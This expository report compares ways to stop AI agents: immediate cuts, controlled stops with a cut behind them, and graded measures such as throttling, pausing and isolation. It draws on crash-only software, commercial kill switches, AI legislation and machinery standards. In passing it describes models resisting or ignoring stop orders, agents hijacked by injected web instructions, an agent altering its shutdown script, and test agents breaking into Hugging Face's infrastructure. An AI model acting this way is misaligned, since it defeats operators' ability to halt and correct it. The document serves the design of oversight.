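An immediate cut leaves 401 records in the old database and 600 in the new one, with one customer in both. No data is lost, but neither database is complete, and a clerk who looks in only one will miss hundreds of customers. If the agent had worked in the opposite order, deleting each original before writing the copy, the 600th record would have existed only in the program's memory when the cut came, and would have been lost unless the company had a backup.

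In a controlled stop, the harness lets the agent delete the 600th original, saves the position, and then exits. This takes less than half a second and leaves no duplicates, but the customer list is still awkwardly split, with 400 records in one database and 600 in the other.

The agent might instead use the grace period to try to finish the job. Moving the remaining records would take about 200 seconds, but the default grace period is 30 seconds, so the agent would move roughly 60 more before the kill signal arrived, quite possibly in the middle of a record. Moving everything back would take about 300 seconds. The only orderly halt that fits within the grace period is at the end of the current record, and a developer has to build in that stopping point beforehand.

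| Kind of stop | Old database | New database | What remains to sort out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate cut, copying first | 401 | 600 | A split list and one duplicate |
| Immediate cut, deleting first | 400 | 599 | A split list and one lost record |
| Controlled stop after the current record | 400 | 600 | A split list |
| Attempt to finish, killed after 30 seconds | About 340 | About 660 | A split list and perhaps a duplicate |
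| Immediate cut, with rollback outside the agent | 1,000 | 0 | The whole move, to do again |

The last row assumes a different design. A separate program holds the copies in a staging area and doesn't delete any originals until all 1,000 copies are ready. If the agent is cut off before then, the program discards the copies, and the company loses at most five minutes of work.

Rollback cannot recall an email. If the agent had emailed each customer a new account number as soon as it moved their record, rollback would have left 599 people with numbers that no longer existed. The gate in Atomix would have held those emails until the whole move had succeeded.

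Cutting off an agent's access carelessly can be worse than any case in the table. Suppose the operator revokes the credential for the new database but forgets to revoke the one for the old database. If the agent doesn't check that each copy has arrived before it deletes the original, it will keep deleting two customers' records a second without saving copies.

Even after a complete cut, the operator may not know exactly what happened. The agent could have sent the instruction to delete the 600th original just before the cut and not yet received a reply. Joshi's rule is to log every such action before it starts and, after a crash, to mark the outcome of any unfinished action as unknown. Someone should then check that outcome before repeating the action. This leaves the operator with one record to look up instead of 1,000.

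That check has to happen before the agent runs again. Under the default restart policy in Kubernetes, a killed agent would restart, find the 600th record at the top of the old database and copy it a second time. The documentation's example of a one-time task is a migration with the restart policy set to "Never".

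## The case for an immediate cut

The company moving customer records could let its agent finish the current record, or stop it immediately and clean up afterwards. People who think agents should always be stopped immediately accept a duplicate record and a split list because they want a stop that does not depend on the agent.

A controlled stop relies on part of the agent's software to wind the work down, and that part may be what has failed. If a hidden instruction on a web page has hijacked the agent, the model may follow the hijacker's instructions instead of the order to stop. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) found that stop messages placed where an agent would read them worked only some of the time, and that success depended heavily on the model. An operator can kill the process, revoke the credentials and cut the connection without the model's cooperation, which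 is especially important because some models have tried to resist being switched off.

Someone can cut off an agent immediately without knowing who runs it. In July 2026, during an OpenAI test of its models' hacking abilities, about 700 agents broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, as Perez recounts, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Because Hugging Face didn't know who the operator was, it could not have asked them for an orderly wind-down.

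A grace period also gives a faulty agent more time to act. If the agent moving customer records had begun deleting originals without copying them, a 30-second grace period would let it delete another 60. For this reason, a November 2026 TechTarget guide to kill switches recommends that they take effect within fractions of a second.

An immediate cut is also easier to test. To test a controlled stop thoroughly, developers would have to order it at many stages of many tasks, and a model that winds down properly in one trial may not do so in the next. To test a cut, they have to check whether anything is still acting afterward, which takes some work but does not depend on how the model responds. TechTarget recommends regular drills that time the response, confirm that the credentials no longer work and make sure the agent cannot ignore the signal.

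### Crash-only software

The argument for stopping software immediately is older than AI agents. In *Crash-Only Software*, Candea and Fox (2003) proposed that the programs behind internet services should stop only by crashing and start only by recovering from a crash.

"Crash-Only Software" (Candea and Fox, 2003) starts from the fact that nobody can build a large system that never crashes. Developers therefore have to make their software able to survive a sudden stop. Once they have, an orderly shutdown is an extra path through the program that someone has to write and maintain. That path can have its own bugs, and if it hangs, someone has to kill the program anyway.

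Candea and Fox thought that designers often kept a separate path for orderly shutdown because it let the system run faster. Many Unix file systems held recent changes in memory because writing each one to disk immediately was slow. An orderly shutdown saved those changes, while a crash could lose them and leave the disk needing a lengthy repair. This design made everyday work faster but crashes worse, which Candea and Fox considered a bad tradeoff for a service that has to stay available.

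They also compared how long three systems took to restart:

| System | Orderly restart | Restart after a crash | Time saved by crashing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red Hat 8, a version of Linux | 104 s | 75 s | 28% |
| JBoss 3.0, a program that runs business applications | 47 s | 39 s | 17% |
| Windows XP | 61 s | 48 s | 21% |

The orderly figures include shutdown time, while the crash figures cover only recovery. Candea and Fox called the comparison casual, and it gives only one pair of times for each system. Restart speed also matters much less to someone halting a dangerous agent than to someone keeping a website running. The finding that neither kind of restart lost important data is more useful for halting agents. The Red Hat machine avoided such loss partly because its file system kept a log of changes, which let it recover without checking the whole disk.

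Candea and Fox propose giving each component an off switch that runs none of the component's own code, such as the Unix kill signal or a command that switches off the virtual machine it runs on, so that the switch works however badly the component is behaving. They would use it even when they only suspect a fault. In their prototype, restarting one component took less than a second, so crashing a healthy component by mistake could do less harm than leaving a faulty one running. The same reasoning would let an operator who suspects an agent is misbehaving cut it off first and investigate afterwards, provided that a mistaken cut does little harm.

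Recovery code is usually unreliable because it seldom runs, so its bugs stay hidden until an emergency. A crash-only system runs its recovery code at every start, so developers find the bugs in ordinary use. When Candea and Fox's group subjected their crash-only prototype to faults, it completed 78% more client requests than a version that could not restart its components individually.

That result comes from work aimed at keeping a service available, so crashed components restart as soon as possible. An agent that someone has stopped for safety should stay stopped, so its operator would adopt the crash but require a person's decision before recovery.

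### What the argument requires of an agent's tools

Candea and Fox set conditions for crashing a program safely, most of which concern the systems around it. The examples below apply these conditions to agents, which did not exist in their present form when the paper appeared in 2003.

A crash-only program keeps all its important information in separate stores that can survive a crash. An agent built this way would have to save its plan and progress in a database as it worked, instead of relying on the harness's memory.

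Most requests also have to be idempotent, meaning that sending one twice has the same effect as sending it once. A request to set a customer's address is idempotent, but a request to pay a supplier €500 is idempotent only if it includes a reference number that lets the bank reject a repeat. In the record-moving example, each copy could include the customer's number and overwrite any earlier copy. After an immediate cut, a restarted agent could then safely copy the 600th record again and delete the original, leaving no duplicate.

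Finally, other programs should stop waiting for the agent after a set time, and anything the agent has reserved should be released unless the agent renews its claim. Without these limits, an agent cut off while holding a database lock could keep everyone else out indefinitely.

Credentials can expire in the same way. If an agent had to renew its credential every five minutes, it would lose access within five minutes of the operator refusing a renewal, even if every attempt to revoke the old one failed. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed a similar scheme for hardware, in which chips would run only with a valid authorisation, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*.

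Candea and Fox expected crash-only systems to handle fewer requests per second, and accepted that some applications would never fit the design.

### Kill switches on sale

Several software companies now sell kill switches for agents. Most of these products block the agent's access to something it needs but leave its process running.

MuleSoft, a company owned by Salesforce, sells a product called Agent Kill Switch. It acts at model proxies, the gateways that pass an agent's requests to the model. Once an operator quarantines an agent, the proxies refuse its requests, so its harness receives no further replies. The operator can stop a single request, a session, one agent or a customer's entire account.

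MuleSoft argues that operators hesitate to use a drastic control when the signs are ambiguous, and that an easily reversible stop removes the reason to wait. ISO 13850 similarly aims to spare the person at the button from weighing the effects. MuleSoft says its restore command returns the agent to its exact state before the stop, but the outside world may have changed by then. For instance, a seat the agent was holding may have gone to someone else.

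According to the product's instructions, MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, the block works only at proxies where someone has applied the policy, and reviewers must look at a flagged agent's case before they can quarantine it from the review screen. A command that the harness launched before the block may also keep running, because it no longer needs the model.

According to MintMCP's *Operational controls*, one setting makes its gateway reject every tool call from an organisation. Open sessions fail at their next request, with no grace period.

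The kill switch from Okta, a company that manages digital identities, is slower. An administrator has to disable the agent's record, its linked application and the server that authorises it. The agent then cannot obtain new tokens (temporary credentials), but its existing tokens work until they expire unless the administrator revokes them too. An agent with a one-hour token could therefore keep acting for most of an hour after the administrator disables it.

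The name "kill switch" also covers more modest features. ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* (2026) describes an automatic control that stops an agent from running repeatedly on the same record, mainly so that customers don't pay for useless work.

The time people take to decide can matter more than the kind of stop. Axios reports that since the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI staff have to pause an agent's activity when a monitoring system raises an alarm, unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An agent deleting two records a second could delete 3,600 in that time. A 30-second grace period would add 60, so an immediate cut would save less than 2% of the total. It would save a much larger share if the trigger were automatic, and OpenAI says it wants fully autonomous shutdowns for severe problems.

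### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the intrusion. In late November the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants it passed before the current Congress ends in January.

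Under the bill, the Department of Homeland Security would require certain AI companies to maintain the technical ability to stop a model from producing output, end users' access to it, suspend particular accounts, and shut the system down. The rules would apply to systems built with more than $100 million worth of computing power, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year.

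After a serious incident, the department could order a company to use these powers. Serious incidents include sabotage of a shutdown instruction, a system hiding its actions from monitoring, and unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. Defying an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

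The bill is more flexible than its title suggests. Orders must be proportionate to the incident, and the department must consider milder measures, such as slowing a system down, disabling one capability or moving dependent work to a backup. It must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. The bill sets no deadline for a shutdown to take effect. It would therefore require companies to have a cut available, but wouldn't make it the normal way to stop a system.

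It would also not have covered the Hugging Face intrusion, the event that prompted it. Its definition of an incident excludes structured testing, and the intrusion began during a test with a model that OpenAI had not released.

### Cancelling every order at once

Financial regulators required a kill function for automated trading years before the current AI agents existed. The European Union's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, sets technical rules for firms that trade by algorithm under MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets. Article 12 requires a firm to be able to cancel immediately, as an emergency measure, any or all of the unexecuted orders it has sent to trading venues.

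*Kill functionality* (2017), guidance from the European Securities and Markets Authority, says a single decision must be enough for a trading firm to withdraw all its orders, or any chosen group of them, at once, though the firm doesn't need one button for all its systems. In practice, the user may also have to confirm the request, as on the cancellation page described in CQG's *Emergency Controls*, part of the help for a trading platform. A machine's emergency stop button requires no confirmation.

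The rules share two features with the crash-only design. The stop must be available from outside the firm's own system. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires a trading venue to be able to cancel a member's waiting orders if the member asks and is technically unable to delete them. Firms must also test their controls, including the kill function, every year to check that they can withstand twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months.

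Firms often use algorithms that other companies supply, as they do with AI models. ESMA's non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) advises them to make sure they can suspend or terminate an outsourced algorithm without the provider's consent or help.

However, Article 12 covers only orders that have not gone through. The firm still owns any shares the algorithm has already bought, and cancelling the other orders may leave it worse off. Suppose an algorithm has bought €1 million of shares in one carmaker and has an order waiting to sell €1 million of shares in another, so that the firm would lose little if the whole market fell. The kill function cancels the sale. If both share prices then fall by 3%, the firm loses €30,000 that the sale would have offset.

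RTS 6 separately requires firms to have arrangements for managing the orders and positions that remain, and to be able to shut an algorithm down without causing disorderly trading. The precedent therefore supports an immediate cut for actions still waiting, such as the emails held at Atomix's gate, but someone else has to deal with the actions that have already taken effect.

### Actions that a restart cannot recover

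The main objection to applying the crash-only argument to agents is that an agent's completed actions are often harder to deal with than the shares a firm holds, which it can usually sell. Candea and Fox limited their proposal to services inside one data centre, run by one organisation and handling mostly short requests. The program's designers could also choose its databases. An agent, by contrast, may work for hours on other companies' systems.

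If an operator cuts off an AI travel agent after it has bought a flight but before it has booked a hotel, the customer has a ticket and nowhere to stay. Restarting the agent can recover its notes but cannot make the airline give a refund. Candea and Fox suggested that when a program cannot safely repeat a request, it could undo the request, compensate for it or tolerate the inconsistency. If the ticket is non-refundable, tolerating the inconsistency may be the only option left.

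Defenders of the immediate cut can reply that a controlled stop would not recover the fare either. Both kinds of stop leave in place whatever the agent finished before the order to stop. They differ in how they treat the action under way when the order arrives and in any tidying up the agent might do during a grace period. A person or a separate program could do that tidying up instead, working from a log, much as a trading firm's staff take over its remaining positions.

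That reply is weaker if the work is urgent, because the cut itself can do harm. An agent might be ten seconds from restoring a company's payment system that it took offline for an update. A cut at that point would leave customers unable to pay until someone read the log and worked out the remaining steps.

Candea and Fox also left out failures in which a component keeps running but produces wrong results, which is how a hijacked agent fails. If the agent had added a thief's bank details to a list of suppliers, the database would preserve them through the crash just as it preserves valid entries. The cut would prevent more false entries, but someone would still have to find the existing ones. A grace period would not help, because the hijacked agent would be making the corrections.

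The objection is therefore strongest when the agent is working properly. Operators also stop agents because a budget has run out, a server needs maintenance or a customer has changed their mind. If the travel agent reached its spending limit after booking the flight but before booking the hotel, stopping it immediately would protect nobody and would leave the customer without a room.

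## The case for a controlled stop with a cut behind it

Paragraph 4(e) of *Article 14*, the European Union AI Act's rule on human oversight, requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure, so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state". The AI travel agent that someone cuts off before it books the hotel is unlikely to count as high-risk, but it shows how a system can halt without reaching a safe state, since its customer is left stranded.

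Supporters of a controlled stop would copy category 1. A stop command would start an orderly halt, and after a set time the agent would lose its ability to act, whether or not the halt had succeeded.

### What the AI Act leaves open

Article 14 does not define a safe state, set a time limit for reaching one, or specify whether the system must reach it on its own. An immediate cut would comply if nothing dangerous followed from it. Overseers need to be given these powers only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a company could argue that a simple system needs only an off switch.

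The missing definition matters for an insulin pump controlled by AI, one of two running examples in a guide to Article 14 from AESIA (2025), Spain's agency for supervising AI. If the software begins to order too much insulin, the pump has to stop acting on its commands at once. But a patient who relies on the pump will also come to harm after some hours without insulin. The safe state may therefore be a pump that keeps delivering a low dose set in advance by a doctor, with the AI disconnected. AESIA, whose guide is not binding, interprets paragraph 4(e) as requiring a way to deactivate the system, but the patient would also need the pump to keep delivering insulin.

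Other laws are no more precise. Perez examined forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found that only seven had binding requirements on stopping. None gave a complete account of how to coordinate a stop, what the stop must preserve or when operation may resume.

Article 14 was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as deciding who receives public aid, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. A system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but systems meant for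 public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

The Commission must add rules for AI in industrial robots to the Machinery Regulation, and those rules must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14. From August 2028, a robot run by AI might therefore need both an emergency stop that ends with the power off and a way to interrupt the AI that leaves it in a safe state. A well-designed category 1 stop could meet both requirements.

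A draft European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, may fill some of the gaps. The German standards institute DIN published it on 7 August 2026 as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and took comments until 7 October. One clause, titled "Safe state transition", is grouped under human intervention with clauses on disregarding, overriding and reversing a system's output. "Transition" suggests a process that takes some time, though a very short one might qualify. The clause on "Reaction timeframe" comes under risk management, so the drafters seem to want the time allowed for a response to depend on the hazard, much as the choice of stop category does in ISO 13850. The committee may still change the draft before adopting it.

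### California's "full shutdown"

The California Legislature passed *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) in late August 2024, which would have required large AI models to have a stop function. The governor vetoed it on 29 September.

The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost above $100 million, as well as some large modifications of such models. Before starting to train one, a developer would have had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown". This meant stopping the training, the operation of the model and the operation of every derivative the developer controlled. The definition did not include copies controlled by other people.

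A developer carrying out a full shutdown would also have had to "take into account, as appropriate," the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, which the California Legislature defined as assets, systems and networks whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, public health or safety in the state. Lawmakers evidently saw that switching off a model could itself do harm. Their remedy was weak because it left the developer to consider that harm during the shutdown, when time might be short. The bill required a written plan describing the conditions for a shutdown, but not one setting out the order in which to shut things down.

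Suppose a water company used such a model to control its pumps. A developer with a two-stage stop could have agreed beforehand that, on an order to stop, the pumps would first return to their ordinary controls and the model would be switched off a minute later. The word "promptly" allowed this delay. The designer would have weighed the disruption in advance, as clause 4.1.1.6 of ISO 13850 requires for machines, so the person ordering the shutdown would not have had to.

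### Putting a limit on a failed halt

Supporters of an immediate cut object that a grace period gives a faulty agent more time to act. Supporters of a controlled stop reply that the cut that follows limits this time, so a designer can estimate the worst an agent could do in it and choose the grace period accordingly.

The comparison can be put as a simple calculation. Let *C* be the cost of the mess after an immediate cut, and *H* the smaller cost after a successful orderly halt. Let *p* be the chance that the halt fails, *r* the damage a failing agent does each second, and *T* the length of the grace period. Assume that a failing agent acts for the whole grace period and then leaves the same mess as an immediate cut. The expected costs are:

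- immediate cut: *C*
- controlled stop: (1 − *p*)*H* + *p*(*C* + *rT*)

The controlled stop causes less loss on average when (1 − *p*)(*C* − *H*) is greater than *prT*. The left side is the average loss avoided when orderly halts work, and the right side is the average loss added when they fail.

In the record-moving example, suppose an orderly halt saves the €50 of a clerk's time it would take to sort out a half-moved record. A faulty agent wrongly deletes two records a second, and each costs €100 to restore, so it does €200 of damage a second.

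| Grace period | Most a faulty agent could add | Failure rate at which the two stops cost the same |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | €200 | 20% |
| 5 seconds | €1,000 | 4.8% |
| 30 seconds | €6,000 | 0.8% |

Finishing the current record takes at most half a second, so a healthy agent doesn't need the other 29.5 seconds of the usual 30-second container grace period. With a one-second limit, the controlled stop is the better choice unless the halt fails more than one time in five. With the 30-second default, that threshold falls to about one in 120.

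The value of *p* also depends on why someone ordered the stop. It may be tiny when a server needs maintenance and close to 1 when an intruder has hijacked the agent. An average over both cases would mislead, as it did for the conveyor belt. The middle column is the safer guide for emergencies because it holds even if every halt fails. A company that could not tolerate two wrongly deleted records would have to cut the agent off at once or have something other than the agent wind down its work.

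These limits hold only if the cut is unconditional. The countdown has to start when the stop is ordered, and the agent must have no way to pause or reset it. If the agent finishes early, its access can end early. As in monitored machine stops, a separate program could also cut the agent off as soon as it does anything outside its permitted winding-down steps, such as starting on record 601.

### Agents designed to accept a stop

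A grace period is more useful if the agent can be relied on to use it to stop. Researchers have tried to design such agents, but they have mostly studied whether an agent accepts an order to stop and have given less attention to the condition in which it leaves its work.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error which actions bring rewards. When an operator presses the button in the paper's model, a different policy, or rule for choosing actions, temporarily replaces the agent's own. For instance, a robot that has wandered towards a road could follow an interruption policy that drives it back indoors. The interruption is controlled, and because the agent keeps running afterwards, it is closer to category 2 than to category 1.

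"Safely Interruptible Agents" (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) addresses the worry that an agent that loses rewards whenever someone interrupts it might learn to avoid the button or disable it. The paper proves that one common learning method, Q-learning, does not pick up this bias, because it estimates the value of the best available action regardless of which action the agent took. Another method, Sarsa, learns from the actions taken and needs a small change to avoid the bias. In the proofs, the chance that an interruption takes effect approaches certainty but never reaches it, so that the agent can keep learning what would have happened without the interruption. An emergency stop has to work every time, so this kind of interruption would still need a cut behind it.

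*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli et al., 2025) approaches the problem through an agent's preferences. If an agent scored its options on one ordinary scale and obeying a stop was worth 1,000 points, a task worth 1,001 points would give it a reason to disobey. Under non-Archimedean utilities, one aim can rank so far above another that no amount of the second makes up for any loss of the first. An agent that ranked stopping this way would consider its task only when choosing between options that satisfied the stop equally well.

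Absolute priority means the agent must stop, but it doesn't define what stopping involves. If stopping means doing nothing more, the agent is not allowed even to delete the original of the 600th record, and the systems around it have to manage the move to a safe state. If stopping includes winding down, somebody has to define winding down narrowly enough that the agent cannot count the remaining 400 records as part of it.

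*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) explores the stranger idea of giving an AI the main goal of being shut down. The AI would do useful work either as a second-best goal or as a condition of being shut down. An AI too weak to reach its own off switch would do the work, but one that became dangerously capable would use its new abilities to switch itself off.

The proposed set-up has one sandbox, or closed environment, inside another. The inner one is deliberately weak, with a simple shutdown button just outside it, and the outer one is as strong as the designers can make it. Conitzer suggests, for example, a public web page that opens the inner sandbox when the AI visits it. An AI that gained free access to the web could then shut itself down immediately and would have no reason to do anything else with that access.

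Conitzer wants the AI to shut down "gracefully and quickly", with little effect on the world, and acknowledges that this is hard to specify. An AI trying to shut down might first create other powerful AI systems to make sure it stayed off. It might also rearrange its surroundings to make staying off more likely, or delay the shutdown. Ordinary training could also cause problems, because a model that has learned to complete every objective it receives may respond to an instruction to shut down quickly by finishing its other work first. An agent that used its grace period to move more customer records would be making the same mistake on a small scale.

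Conitzer also argues that the button probably has to actually turn the AI off. Otherwise the AI could go on acting after pressing it, perhaps gathering resources to make sure that the press had counted. This is a good argument for the cut at the end of a category 1 stop, because without it, stopping can become another task that the agent pursues indefinitely.

### Who carries out the orderly halt

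A designer could have the agent, a fixed script in the program around the model, or a second controller wind down the work. Whichever does it, the final cut must not depend on the part being stopped. Both the three options and this rule are inferences from how the systems work. A category 1 stop on a machine follows the same rule, since the motor may do the braking but something else has to remove its power. The AI Act has a similar idea in the explanatory text before its articles. Under Recital 73, high-risk systems should, where appropriate, have built-in constraints that "cannot be overridden by the system itself".

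**The agent winds itself down.** The agent usually has the most information about its unfinished work. If it is halfway through an unusual software update, it may be the only part of the system that can determine whether undoing it is safer than finishing. It can also write a note for whoever takes over. But the agent may be the part that has gone wrong, and a hijacked agent could use the wind-down time to hide what it has done.

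This arrangement passes the test if another program runs the timer, ends the processes and revokes the credentials. It fails if the cut happens only after the agent reports that it has finished, or if the agent has administrator rights over the platform meant to shut it down. Conitzer's AI would also fail if the only way to shut it down were for the AI to press the button itself, but Conitzer proposes the scheme as a failsafe to combine with other safety techniques.

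**A script shuts the agent down.** When the harness receives the stop order, it stops sending requests to the model and runs a fixed list of steps. In the customer records example, it would confirm that the 600th copy had arrived, delete the original, save the position and exit. The model takes no part in these steps, so a hijacked model cannot prolong them. Developers can also test the script at every point in the move and expect the same result each time.

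A script handles only the situations its author foresaw. In the case of the unusual software update, it can detect that a command is running, but it can only wait for the command or kill it. The script also isn't independent of the agent, because it runs in the harness, which is part of what is being stopped. The harness may hang, and an agent with permission to edit files on its own computer might alter the script. The final cut therefore has to come from outside the harness, such as from the operating system or the service that issues the agent's credentials.

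**A second controller takes over.** A separate program with its own credentials, like Lu's shutdown controller, winds down the work, so the operator can cut the agent off first, without delay. In the travel example, the agent would lose its access immediately after buying the flight, and the controller would book a room from a pre-approved list. For the insulin pump, the controller could be a simple circuit that delivers the doctor's preset dose.

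This design passes the test most easily for the agent, since neither the halt nor the cut needs the agent's help. But a controller that can make bookings or delete records can also do damage, so it needs a cut as well. If the controller is another AI model, it may share the agent's faults, or it may read a malicious web page in the agent's log and follow the same instruction the agent did. Adding another controller to watch this one would create the same problem with the new controller. A plain timer that revokes the controller's credentials would solve the problem, provided that neither the agent nor the controller can change the timer.

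| Who winds down the work | Main advantage | Main weakness | Where the final cut has to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | Knows the unfinished work | May be the part that has failed | Outside the model and its harness |
| A fixed script in the harness | Needs no cooperation from the model | Handles only foreseen situations | Outside the harness |
| A second controller | Works after the agent has lost its access | Can do harm of its own | Outside both the agent and the controller |

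The designs can also work in sequence. A company might give its agent one second to finish the current record, then cut it off and let a separate program check the result and release any locks. An agent that was working properly could use what it knows to finish the record, while a faulty one could make at most two more bad deletions before the separate program took over.

Each of these designs costs more to build than a kill switch, and the expense is hard to justify for an agent that only drafts documents. A shutdown script also needs updating whenever the agent gets a new tool. If nobody updates it, the controlled stop will gradually become less suited to the agent's work, and operators will have to rely more on the cut.

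## The case for several grades of stop, and who should choose between them

A company that builds a controlled stop, with an immediate stop as backup, can still only end an agent's work. That is drastic when the agent has merely aroused suspicion. Some researchers and developers would add milder measures, so that an operator could slow or pause an agent while finding out what is wrong.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus is a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report on agents says people should be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, using controls the agent cannot tamper with. It recommends that developers provide a range of interventions, from throttling and pausing through isolation to full termination, and that the companies deploying agents set the thresholds for intervening, in proportion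 to the seriousness of the problem.

This advice draws partly on the "containment ladder" in *AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025). The lower rungs limit how often an agent can call its tools and cut it off from sensitive resources, and the top rung is a kill switch from which it cannot recover. The aim is to contain a risk quickly "without unnecessarily disabling useful functionality".

### What each grade would do

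Suppose a shop's customer-service agent answers questions and issues refunds of up to €50 each, at most two a minute. A monitor warns that a fraudster may have hijacked it, and the staff need 30 minutes to check.

| Response during the 30 minutes | Most the agent could pay the fraudster | What honest customers lose |
|---|---|---|
| None | €3,000 | Nothing |
| Throttling to one refund every five minutes | €300 | Prompt refunds |
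| Pausing the agent | Nothing, if the pause holds | All service |
| Isolating it from the payment system | Nothing | Refunds, but not answers |
| Terminating it | Nothing | All service, and any conversation the agent had not saved |

Throttling has no counterpart among the stop categories, because a throttled agent keeps working. It suits work that must continue and in which no single action can do much harm. If this agent could issue a refund of €50,000, slowing it down would offer little protection.

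Isolation looks like the best choice here, but only if the staff have guessed the fraudster's aim correctly. If the fraudster wanted customers' home addresses, an isolated agent could still reveal them in its answers. Isolation can also leave more of the service running than a pause does, so the grades do not form a simple scale from mild to severe.

The milder grades are most useful when a warning comes early and may be wrong. Perez cites work by Dhodapkar and Pishori on agents that drift out of bounds through small, sensible-looking steps. Their monitor caught 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. At that point the agent has done nothing wrong, so an operator may be more willing to pause it than to kill it.

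### Pausing as the counterpart of category 2

To pause an agent, the harness stops sending requests to the model and stops carrying out its replies, but keeps the conversation, the plan and the credentials. When someone resumes the agent, it continues from the same point.

Pausing an agent is closest to a category 2 machine stop, which leaves the power on. No source makes this comparison, but people would use the two for similar reasons. A machinist can stop to measure a half-finished workpiece and then carry on. Similarly, an operator could pause the agent that is moving customer records, check that the 600th copy had arrived, and let the agent continue.

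Machinery standards do not accept a category 2 stop as an emergency stop because the motor can still move. Similarly, a paused agent's credentials still work, so it can act again as soon as anyone resumes it, perhaps by mistake.

Pausing an agent while its credentials still work may be riskier than stopping a motor while leaving it powered. A monitored motor can move a part only a set distance before the drive removes its torque. A separate program could watch a paused agent's accounts and revoke its credentials at the first sign of activity, but that first action might be a large payment. However fast the monitor reacts, the agent's permissions determine how much harm one action can do.

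A pause may also fail to stop all of the work. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* points out that an agent may already have given tasks and access keys to other agents, and that "killing the parent does not recall the children". Pausing the parent would also leave those other agents running.

Stanford Law School describes a kill switch that records the agent's state as it stops. This would give an operator much of the convenience of a pause with less of the risk. The operator could end the process and revoke the credentials, then restart the agent from the saved state with new credentials once it was safe. Resuming would take longer than after a pause, and someone would have to deliberately restore the agent's access.

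### The burden of choosing

The main objection to several grades of stop is that someone has to choose between them, possibly in an emergency. ISO 13850 requires an emergency stop that people can use without weighing its effects. In the refund example, choosing isolation over a pause meant judging what the fraudster wanted, which the staff needed 30 minutes to find out.

The objection is weaker against the Singapore Consensus than it first appears, because deployers would set the thresholds and could do so before any emergency. A system with four grades of stop doesn't need four buttons. The person stopping the agent could choose the grade, the designer could fix it in advance, or it could depend on the system's condition at that moment.

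Letting a person choose the grade of stop makes most sense when that person is trained and has time. Under California's rules for oil refineries, which Perez describes, any employee can recommend a partial or complete shutdown on safety grounds, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit can order one. An organization running an AI agent could let all its staff raise an alarm but leave the choice of grade to an engineer on call.

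Trained people still make mistakes. At a DuPont chemical plant in Texas in 2014, the control room received several high-pressure alarms. Staff blamed a familiar problem with condensate in the pipes, but the cause was a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers. The engineer on call for an agent could misread an alarm in the same way and choose the wrong grade of stop, however well the designer had built each one.

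Practice may help. According to the Singapore companion report, Anthropic found that experienced users of its agents automatically approve more actions than other users, but also interrupt the agents more often. But these users were supervising their own work, and most people who come across an agent in trouble won't have had that practice.

### Escalators: the designer chooses

Escalators have two kinds of stop. A "glide stop", used for ordinary halts, slows the steps gradually so that riders don't pitch forward. An emergency stop halts them immediately, and Perez notes that pressing the button needlessly can injure riders.

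In Washington in 1989, the glide stop brought an escalator to rest within 60 inches, or about 1.5 metres. If the steps move at half a metre a second and slow down steadily, stopping over that distance takes about six seconds. A stop that slow is harmless in ordinary use, but a rider whose scarf has caught in the steps may not have six seconds. The emergency button therefore always gives the abrupt stop. The designer has accepted that this will make some riders fall, so that nobody at the button has to weigh the danger of a fall against the danger of a slower stop.

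People may still not use the stop they are given. Washington's transit authority at first did not publicise its escalator stop buttons, because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after a rider's clothing caught in an escalator and strangled the rider.

A marked button may not be enough either. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston. His shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes. Some were willing to help, but none pressed the stop button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes.

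A single quick response cannot show that the campaign worked. But the riders in February had only one button, with no grades to choose between, so a simple control removes only one of the reasons people fail to act. An operator who chooses an agent's kind of stop in advance would also have to make sure people know the stop exists and believe they are allowed to use it.

### Passenger alarms: the train's position chooses

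The best kind of stop for a train depends on where it is. A train that stops in a tunnel because a passenger is ill leaves that passenger further from help. The London Underground therefore gives passengers a single alarm handle that applies the emergency brake if any part of the train is at a platform. Otherwise the handle alerts the driver, and the train continues to the next station.

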